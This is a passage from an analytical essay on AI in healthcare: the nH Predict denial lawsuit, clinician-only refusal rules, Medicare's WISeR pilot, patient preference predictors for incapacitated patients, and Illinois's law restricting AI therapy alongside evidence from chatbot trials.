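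By September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), from August, argues that the company waited too long to raise a defence against one measure of damages, the extra premium members allegedly paid for insurance they did not fully receive. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. So far the case has produced allegations, denials and rulings on procedure, but no finding that the tool caused anyone to lose care.

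### The claim that 90 per cent of refusals are wrong

The best-known number from the lawsuit, a "90 per cent error rate", comes from the complaint's allegation that about 90 per cent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. According to The Hospitalist, the complaint also alleges that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

These two figures cannot give an error rate for all refusals. If 10,000 patients were refused care, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 refusals might all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate higher among appeals than among all refusals. But many people who are too ill or tired to appeal may also have strong cases.

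The 0.2 per cent also looks doubtful for Medicare Advantage. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that members appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. It also reports that federal investigators found that about 95 per cent of appealed refusals of skilled nursing care were reversed, and 97 per cent of those naviHealth handled. An insurer that loses nearly all its appeals should be worried about its refusals. But because the two rates are so close, they are evidence of a problem across Medicare Advantage and provide little evidence about nH Predict.

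The same caution applies to an October 2024 Senate investigation, which the Minnesota court cites. It found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for advance approval of care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth, from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. These figures reflect everything naviHealth did, including its rules on which cases had to go to a doctor, so they do not isolate the effect of the prediction.

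### California's rule that only a clinician may refuse

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care is unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The act also forbids tools that rely solely on data about groups of patients.

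The act would probably not have helped Walter even if she had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. A similar federal rule has applied to those plans since January 2024. Medicare officials told Ross and Herman that a predicted length of stay "alone" cannot justify ending care, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. A plan might still comply if it cites the prediction alongside other reasons for refusing care.

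Under both rules, software may approve a request or put it in a queue, but only a person may refuse it. This makes sense because a wrong refusal harms one sick person, while a wrong approval costs money that all members share. The rule can also give doctors more time for difficult cases. Doctors with 100 hours for 1,000 requests can spend six minutes on each, but if software safely approves 800 of them, they can spend half an hour on each of the rest.

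But under naviHealth's procedure, doctors already made all the refusals, and most of the alleged pressure fell on the people who could approve care. An approval for 17 days also becomes a refusal on the 18th unless someone renews it. California's ban on software that delays or modifies care may cover some of this, but a regulator would have to study review dates and staff targets as well as check for a doctor's signature. By contrast, the European Union's top court has held that a score can itself count as a decision if others rely on it heavily.

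Requiring a particular person to sign a refusal also does not ensure that the person reads the claim. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system that allegedly let its doctors sign refusals in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked a California federal court in October to approve a class of 3 million members.

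### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely requires advance approval, but in January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval first, or provide the treatment and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

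WISeR has the same asymmetry as California's act, because only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria. But Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. If the share were 15 per cent, a company would earn $3,000 when its clinician refused a $20,000 treatment and nothing when she approved it. Medicare can audit the companies, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which should limit the damage from wrong refusals. Paying a fixed fee for each review, whatever the outcome, would be safer still.

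Reliable results will probably take some time, because evaluations of Medicare pilots usually appear well after the first year. To judge whether the pilot succeeded, evaluators will need to know what happened to the patients whose requests were refused as well as whether spending fell, since wrong refusals also save money.

### Duties to the patient and to the payer

A doctor who treats a patient is supposed to put that patient first, but a medical director at an insurer works for the insurer and has usually never met the patient. The American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics says that doctors in this role keep their core duty to act in patients' interests. It says they should apply the plan's rules evenly and put patients' interests above any financial or other interest the job gives them.

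Refusing a request can be consistent with those duties. Other members pay for days that a patient does not need, and an operation that will not help still carries risks. A medical director who reads the file, applies Medicare's criteria and refuses the request has done nothing unethical. The conflict arises when her employer rewards the refusal itself. In 2023 the association called for insurers' reviewers to examine the patient's records before refusing care, to have relevant expertise and to have no incentive to refuse. If the 1 per cent target worked as the former employees describe, it fails the last condition. WISeR's payments come close to failing it, although the incentive falls on the company and may not reach the clinician who signs.

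Treating doctors also have a conflict, because they can often get care covered by exaggerating. In a survey published in the medical journal JAMA in 2000, 39 per cent of American doctors admitted to bending insurers' rules for patients in the previous year, for example by overstating how ill someone was. The Veterans Administration doctors Lipsky described did something similar when they listed patients for admission in order to treat them as outpatients. The association's principles require honesty in all professional dealings, so it expects doctors to argue openly and appeal, which is a lot to ask when the patient may die before the appeal is decided.

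Coordinators are also licensed professionals, but they had less power than either group of doctors. Lynch told angry families she was only a messenger, and said that meeting her targets meant disregarding what patients needed. If UnitedHealth wants nH Predict to be only a guide, it could leave the predicted date out of the file the medical director reads and stop measuring staff against that date. Coordinators could still use the estimate to order the ramp.

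## Predicting what a dying patient would have wanted

Philosophers and doctors have proposed software that would predict what a patient who can no longer speak would choose if she could. Families of intensive care patients often face this question. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* followed 748 people who had made decisions for intensive care patients, most of them the patient's spouse or child. A third of the patients died in the unit, nearly all of them after staff had limited their life support. Only 40 per cent had completed an advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want after losing the capacity to decide.

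*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

### Substituted judgement

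In many countries S's relatives, as her surrogates, should decide by substituted judgement, which means making the choice she would have made. A husband who would hate to live on a feeding tube himself should still keep his wife's in place if she would have wanted it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that following that choice is right.

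The main alternative is the best-interests standard, under which the decision-maker chooses whatever does most for the patient's welfare. English law uses this standard but requires decision-makers to consider the patient's past wishes, so they still need to know what those wishes were. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI predictions to improve best-interests decisions as well.

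Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assign prediction to machines and leave people to decide how much each outcome matters. That division is hard to apply here because the machine would be predicting how much each outcome mattered to the patient.

### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked each patient whether they would want a treatment, such as resuscitation, if they had an illness such as a stroke followed by months in a coma. They separately asked the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

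Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would have picked, and couples or families who had discussed treatment did no better than those who had not. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such discussions only make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people meant to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates.

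This accuracy is better than Earp and his co-authors suggest when they call it close to chance, since random guessing would get a yes-or-no question right only half the time. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a tougher comparison, a simple rule which predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates did better on them than they did overall. Even so, the rule did as well as people who had often known the patient for decades, without using any information about the patient as a person.

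All these figures come from hypothetical illnesses, because researchers cannot ask a comatose patient whether the surrogate was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a daughter could correctly predict her father's answers to a questionnaire and still be wrong about what he would want a year later. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, where they are grieving and under stress. But surrogates might do better, because by then they have watched the patient live with the illness and can question the doctors.

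### Similar people, or the patient's own words

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, the predictor would need a large survey that records people's age, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, along with the treatment they would choose in hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would then link these characteristics to the choices. A doctor would enter a patient's details and condition and get an estimate, for example that 70 per cent of people like her would refuse a ventilator. The prediction would tend to be wrong for someone whose views are unusual for her background.

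Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version to deal with this. They would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on a small set of text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Better still, the patient could answer questions about treatment in advance or choose between options that trade a longer life against pain or cost. After the patient lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want the decision made, and how certain she was. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue even if most young women would not.

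*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the patient left relevant evidence of her wishes, her family and doctors can read it for themselves, and if she left none, such a tool has nothing useful to learn from. The argument is strong, but evidence can be harder to find than the paper assumes. S might have written one revealing message about a friend's coma among 40,000 others, and her husband could not read them all in a week. A search tool could find that message for him without predicting what she would have wanted.

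Either kind of predictor could be tested as surrogates are, by asking people who can still answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) also suggests studying people who are about to lose capacity, and asking them again if they recover. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a planned test of this kind, using data from patients at Harborview, a Seattle hospital. Ahmad, the researcher, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it. The cases he can't check may differ from those he can, as with the defendants whom judges never released. He hopes eventually to predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is roughly as often as surrogates already do.

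### What the experiments found

The best direct comparison with relatives is a Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025). It used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer data about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6 per cent accurate. The models were trained on survey answers, so the result does not show that a language model could do the same with someone's emails.

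Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of these choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 53 per cent with five examples, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent with ten, but few real patients leave ten clear treatment choices behind.

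*CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a 2026 conference abstract by the same researchers, reports better results for 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80 per cent after seeing five. But this was not an end-of-life decision, and a synthetic patient's preferences come from a formula, so they don't change from day to day as a real patient's might. Synthetic patients also have no relatives whose predictions researchers could compare with the model's.

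In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in Singapore in which 15 adults set up an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to speak for them. The participants entered their values, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios before seeing the agent's recommendation. They said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent).

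But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite. The agent therefore matched people's prior choices in 56 cases, or 75 per cent. A rule that ignored the individual, predicting that everyone would want resuscitation in the two scenarios with a better outlook and refuse it in the other three, would have matched 53. So there is little evidence that personal information about the participants helped the agent much. Kenny Choo, who led the team, said in Asia Research News's *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that he would "caution against reading 86.7 percent as a success metric", because agreement can also come from automation bias or an agreeable model. NUS Medicine now has a project to develop a personalised predictor, and the project's page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, quotes the figure without that caution.

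Earp and colleagues are hopeful about another result, in which language models simulated 1,052 people after long interviews about their lives. The simulations matched participants' survey answers about 85 per cent as often as participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. That is true, but the study's 85 per cent is relative to people's own consistency, so the simulations' accuracy was lower. If people repeat their own answers 80 per cent of the time, the simulation is right in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent of cases. This matches the surrogates' figure, although a survey question with several possible answers is harder to guess than a yes or no.

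Average accuracy can also hide which patients a predictor gets wrong. If 80 per cent of people would refuse a treatment, a model that always predicts refusal is right 80 per cent of the time and wrong about every patient who wants to be treated. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained mainly on white patients could therefore wrongly predict that members of these groups would refuse treatment. Hospitals would need to know the error rate for each group, but the headline figures from these experiments don't include it, and fifteen volunteers in Singapore are far too few to measure it.

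On this evidence, predictors are about as accurate as relatives and perhaps slightly better. Most of the designers propose that a relative make the decision after seeing a prediction, but the experiments did not test this. Researchers would have to test that combination directly, as the Colorado trial did with child protection teams.

### Why being right may not be enough

Some critics say that respecting a patient means acting on her own reasons. A daughter who says "she hated depending on anyone" gives a reason her mother might have given, but the fact that 70 per cent of similar women would refuse treatment was never one of her mother's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that families often know what someone wanted without knowing why, and that nobody thinks it disrespectful to act on that knowledge. They also say a language model could point to an old email in which the patient said she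 would never want to live like this. This reply is convincing for the email, because the daughter can read it and judge how serious her mother was, but an explanation that the model composes itself deserves less trust.

Designers also have to decide what to predict. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that she needs for a treatment she badly wants. Earp and colleagues say their tool should follow her deeper values and recommend the drip. That seems humane, but someone has to decide which of her preferences count as fear and which as values. This approach also weakens the usual test of accuracy, which compares predictions with what people say they would choose, and so would count a correct recommendation of the drip as an error.

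A deeper objection is that relatives have authority because of their relationship with the patient, whether or not they predict well. If a nurse guessed an old man's wishes better than his wife of 50 years, few people would let the nurse decide. His wife has shared his life, will bear the consequences of the decision, and has probably made sacrifices for him that he would want to acknowledge. Therapists say their relationship with a client is important in a similar way.

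Earp and colleagues cite the objection that giving families an independent claim over treatment would radically change the law in many places, where the law puts the patient's wishes first. That objection is strong when a wife wants to override wishes she knows about, but weaker when nobody knows what her husband wanted, because her authority then takes none away from him. If he had named her as his surrogate, letting her decide would itself respect his choice, even though chosen surrogates predict patients' wishes no better than others do. But a family member's claim depends on having a real relationship with the patient, so a son who has not visited for 20 years has little claim to decide ahead of a close friend who has visited every week.

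Some patients want their family to decide whatever the outcome. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54 per cent of patients preferred surrogates to make decisions for them. The confidence interval ran from 17 to 90 per cent, because one study reported 2 per cent and the others reported more than 57. Earp and colleagues cite research in which 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. The wish to have family decide therefore seems to depend partly on a belief that they will choose what the patient would have wanted, though for about a fifth of patients it does not. A doctor can respect both groups by asking patients whether they want their family to decide while they can still answer.

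A predictor might also spare relatives some distress. Wendler and Rid's 2011 review of 40 studies found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making these decisions, often for months, and that knowing what the patient wanted tended to help. A prediction could reassure a son who already thinks his father would refuse treatment. But if it contradicts him, he may feel that he has to argue with a machine over whether his father should be treated. Earp and colleagues respond that families could choose not to use the tool, and that doctors already expect families to explain their views. However, a son may find it hard to decline a prediction once he knows that the hospital could make one.

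### When the predictor and the daughter disagree

Ruth, a hypothetical 78-year-old, is on a ventilator after a severe stroke. Her doctors expect her to survive if they continue treatment, but she is unlikely ever to speak or recognise anyone again. She left no advance directive. Her daughter Anna says Ruth would want to continue treatment, while a predictor based on similar people gives a 70 per cent chance that she would refuse it.

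One way to combine the two is to treat Anna as an average surrogate, who is right 68 per cent of the time whatever the patient wants, and to assume that her errors are independent of the predictor's. The odds that Ruth would refuse are then:

(0.70 ÷ 0.30) × (0.32 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 1.1

The chance that Ruth would refuse is then about 52 per cent, so Anna's view and the prediction almost cancel out. If Anna remembers her mother talking last spring about a neighbour on a ventilator, she may be right 90 per cent of the time. That would lower the chance that Ruth would refuse to about 21 per cent, so Anna's reasons matter more than the fact that she disagrees.

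The law in most American states would let Anna decide. In Singapore, as Sim and colleagues explain, doctors deciding about resuscitation don't have to follow even a surrogate the patient has legally appointed. But in either country, the hospital would need a rule for using the prediction.

If the prediction is only evidence, the doctor should ask Anna what she thinks and why before showing her the number, so that the number doesn't influence her first answer. The doctor should then explain where the 70 per cent comes from and how often such predictions are wrong. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the personalised predictor's designers, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors can give predictions "some weight" without following them blindly. If Anna describes the conversation about the neighbour, the doctor should continue treatment. If she says that she can't bear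 to lose her mother, the doctor should gently explain that the question is what Ruth would want, and might suggest continuing for two weeks and then reviewing Ruth's progress together, but Anna still makes the decision.

If the prediction is a tie-breaker, the doctor should not consult it while Anna is the only surrogate and is sure of her answer. The doctor would use it if Anna had a brother with equal authority and the two could not resolve a disagreement by talking. If they were equally reliable, their answers would cancel each other out, leaving the prediction of 70 per cent, and the doctor would withdraw the ventilator. S's husband and parents might need a rule like this. But critics quoted by Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to resolve their disputes. A lead of a few percentage points on one survey question does not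 meet that standard, so for now the doctor should take such a dispute to the hospital's ethics committee or a court.

If the prediction is the default, the doctor should plan to withdraw the ventilator unless Anna gives good evidence against it. Her memory of last spring would probably be enough, but a general sense that her mother was a fighter might not. If it was not enough, the doctor would end Ruth's life support against her daughter's word, even though there is only a 52 per cent chance that Ruth would have refused it. Keeping her on the ventilator could also be a serious wrong, but the doctor can correct that mistake next week.

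A default is easier to justify if the patient chose it. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could use an advance directive to say whether they prefer a surrogate or a predictor to decide. A default may also be the best available choice for a patient who has nobody. Choo told Asia Research News that for a growing number of people the alternative to AI is "nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". A doctor treating such a patient should still look for a neighbour or friend who knew him. The doctor should also sign the decision and record the reasons for it, because no relative will be there to ask for them.

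## Illinois's law on AI in psychotherapy

A wife's claim to decide for her dying husband may rest on their relationship, regardless of how well she predicts his wishes. Therapists make the more practical claim that their relationship with a client helps the client get better. If they are right, a client who talks to software instead may lose part of the treatment.

The Illinois General Assembly wrote a version of this view into law in the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which has been in force since August 2025 and sets out what AI may and may not do in a therapist's practice. The bill passed both chambers without a dissenting vote, as Miller (2025) reported in *AI ‘therapy’ will soon be outlawed here*. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025), one supporter compared chatbot therapists to people who pretend to have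 medical training.

### What the Act allows and forbids

A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support includes scheduling, reminders, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping client records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track progress or find trends, and listing outside services that might help. The therapist is fully responsible for whatever the system produces. If she uses AI for supplementary support and records or transcribes the session, she must first tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get written consent. Accepting a company's general terms of use does not count as consent. The client can withdraw consent after giving it.

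A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in therapeutic communication directly with clients. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" for someone in distress. AI may produce recommendations and treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them.

Under a separate rule, nobody, including a software company, may offer or advertise therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Its definitions of the first two imply a human provider, so only the third is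 much use to a software company.

The Act therefore protects the therapist's relationship with the client more strictly than the therapist's judgement. AI may draft a treatment plan, which takes considerable professional judgement, as long as the therapist approves it. But it may not tell a client that her week sounds hard, which takes very little judgement, even if the therapist approves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 1806* (2025) records an amendment that removed physicians from the definition of a licensed professional. Because psychiatrists are physicians, the limits on therapists' use of AI don't apply to them. Read literally, the amendment also means they may not provide therapy, though a court is unlikely to conclude that Illinois intended such a ban.

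### Five tasks in one practice

The law firm Baker Botts says in its commentary, *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*, that the Act draws a "bright line" between support tasks and therapeutic interaction. Suppose a psychologist in Chicago is treating a man for depression and wants AI to help with five tasks.

The first is booking. Software may offer him an appointment on Thursday at four and send a reminder. If he replies that he can't face getting out of bed, it may offer another day but is not allowed to comfort him.

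The second is writing session notes. The Act allows this but requires his written consent if the tool uses a recording or transcript. The consent rule does not apply if the psychologist dictates her own notes after he leaves. What the tool may write is less clear. It may presumably record that he said he felt hopeless, because those are his words. If it writes that he "presented as hopeless" because he spoke slowly and sighed, it has arguably detected a mental state, which the Act forbids even when the therapist checks the result.

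The third is finding patterns across sessions. The Act's example of permitted analysis uses anonymised data, but the psychologist wants to know about this client, perhaps whether his mood drops after he visits his father. The list of permitted tasks is open-ended, so the Act may allow her to use his identified records. But a tool that traces his mood through six months of transcripts seems to be detecting mental states, while one that plots the depression questionnaires he filled in himself probably is not. The second tool is legally safer, but it covers only what the questionnaires asked about.

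The fourth is drafting a treatment plan, which the Act allows if the therapist reviews and approves the draft. Some of the law's supporters describe it as stricter. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Villivalam law to safeguard residents from use of AI* says the law bars AI from making recommendations for treatment plans. The Act does not specify how long a review should take or whether the therapist must record her reasons. Like an arbitrator with a drafted award, she will find it quicker to approve the draft than to rewrite it.

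The fifth is answering a message he sends at two in the morning, saying that he can't see the point any more. AI is not allowed to reply with reassurance. The law is less clear on whether AI may draft a reply for the psychologist to edit and send. The AI would not be interacting with him directly, but both permitted categories seem to exclude help with therapeutic messages, so a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

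Whether software may read the message and wake her is a harder question. To distinguish it from the messages about parking, the software has to recognise despair or suicidal intent, and the Act forbids therapists to let AI detect mental states. The legislature was probably thinking of software marketed as able to read feelings from faces and voices, but the wording also covers an alarm, which may be the most useful thing AI could do for this client at that hour. An exception for alerts that go straight to a clinician would fix this.

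### The relationship as part of the treatment

Researchers call the relationship between client and therapist the therapeutic alliance. In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin divided it into an emotional bond, agreement on the goals of treatment, and agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them. A client who likes his therapist but sees no point in the diary she asks him to keep has a good bond and poor agreement on tasks.

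The usual measure of alliance is a questionnaire called the Working Alliance Inventory. Its common short form has 12 statements, which the client scores from 1 to 5. In 2018 Christoph Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was almost the same when people worked with a therapist over the internet.

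That is a modest association. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 in 100 clients with a better-than-average alliance would also have a better-than-average outcome, compared with 41 in 100 of the rest. Some of the association may arise because clients who start to feel better tend to think well of their therapist. Studies that track alliance and outcome from session to session have found that each influences the other. Therapists therefore have decent evidence that the alliance matters, but this evidence does not show that clients must form it with a human.

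### Therabot against a waiting list

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, published in NEJM AI in March 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues at Dartmouth College describe the best-known test of that question. They used online advertisements to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on dialogues written by experts, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for four more.

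National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, reports that after eight weeks, depression scores on a scale from 0 to 27 had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51 per cent reduction in depression symptoms, but the waiting-list group improved by more than half as much as the Therabot group. The 3.7-point difference between the groups is still a worthwhile benefit. For anxiety and weight concerns, the differences at four weeks were about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large, though the confidence intervals were wide.

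Users rated their alliance with Therabot 3.59 on average, similar to how outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. They often started conversations themselves, including in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, said the team had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend.

The alliance questionnaire includes a statement that the client believes the therapist likes him. A client can agree with this statement about software and be mistaken. The mistake may not affect his recovery if the alliance works through what he feels, but it matters if he values the relationship because somebody cares what happens to him. Symptom scales would not detect the difference between being cared about and mistakenly believing it.

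The trial also does not show that Therabot can work alone. Staff read its replies only after it had sent them, so they were humans on the loop. They corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so if Therabot answered each once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, or about once for every seven people in the Therabot group. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would need some 14,000 interventions over a similar period. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI is ready to operate "fully autonomously" in mental health.

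Other weaknesses make the size of the benefit uncertain. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot. They had also answered an advertisement, so they were probably more open to AI than most patients. About a quarter were already receiving other treatment. The team that tested Therabot had also built it. Jacobson compared the results with those of the best outpatient therapy, but no participant was assigned to a therapist.

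### Newer trials

Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* describes a larger trial in which researchers in Israel assigned 995 distressed students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, Kai users ended 2.17 points better off than the therapy group and 2.15 better off than the waiting list. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, they also reported an alliance with the chatbot comparable to that with a human therapist.

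Those two differences are nearly identical, so the group therapy did no better for anxiety than a waiting list. Doing better than the group therapy is therefore a low standard, and groups of about 20 give each student little of a therapist's attention. Kai users' own anxiety fell by only about one point, and the rest of the gap arose because the other students got worse during a war. Kai's advantage for depression was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, and professionals could intervene in an emergency. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which seems to analyse the same trial, reports that only 64 per cent of students completed the three-month assessment.

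Some other results are less favourable. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports that a chatbot did not help women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs some of the researchers. Average symptoms fell considerably, but 57 per cent of users did not respond to treatment, and the study had no control group to show how many of the others would have recovered anyway. Users who formed a stronger alliance with the chatbot early on did better, as clients do with human therapists.

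Limbic's press release *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that clinicians who did not know who had conducted each session rated the company's AI above licensed therapists. The clinicians were rating technique, and a well-conducted session may still not help the patient. By contrast, Dolan's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026) describes a chatbot that showed remarkable empathy but had trouble fitting its techniques to the person. This finding raises a difficulty for Illinois's law, which lets AI help choose techniques but forbids it to express empathy.

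### Whom the ban protects

The shortage of therapists is the main argument against such bans. Jacobson says that for each available provider in the United States there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. A therapist who held 25 hour-long sessions a week for 50 weeks could give each of those patients about 47 minutes a year. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is therefore no treatment.

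Many people also use general chatbots for support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one survey in which 24 per cent of American adults had used a language model for mental health support, and another in which nearly half of people with a psychological condition had used a chatbot that way. The Act probably does not prevent this, because a company that sells a general assistant does not offer therapy. But a company would break the law by offering a chatbot as treatment for depression, even if it had tested the chatbot in a trial and hired clinicians to monitor it, unless a court accepted that monitoring counts as conducting therapy. The ban may therefore push distressed people in Illinois towards the products with the least testing.

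Supporters of a ban can point to serious alleged harms. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that five lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises were settled in January 2026. The families alleged that the chatbots had no procedure for getting help when a child talked about self-harm. A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and nobody knows how common such harm is. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that identified 22 types of harm from chatbots but could not determine how often several of the main risks occur.

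A better argument for the ban is accountability. An Illinois therapist can lose her licence, and a client can sue her for negligence. If he threatens to hurt somebody, most American states require or allow her to break confidence to protect that person, a duty that began with California's Tarasoff case in the 1970s. If he stops replying after a message about suicide, she is expected to act. A chatbot has no licence, and the company behind it may have promised only to display a crisis line's number.

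This is a stronger argument against unsupervised chatbots than against all chatbots. Illinois could let a licensed therapist offer her own clients a tested chatbot between sessions, if she were accountable for it and a clinician were always on call. Researchers tested Therabot and Kai with people ready to step in, so this arrangement would be closer to what they tested than a complete ban or an app anyone can download.

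### Other states and the first lawsuits

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. He omits Colorado and Maine, having included only laws he could read on an official source, and adds Utah, which permits such chatbots. Moen writes for a company that makes an app, so it has an interest in these laws. His comparison shows how much they differ:

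| State | Main rule | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | Up to $10,000 |
| Nevada | AI may not claim to be a therapist, and clinicians may not use it in direct care | Up to $15,000 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not sell what users type | Up to $2,500 |

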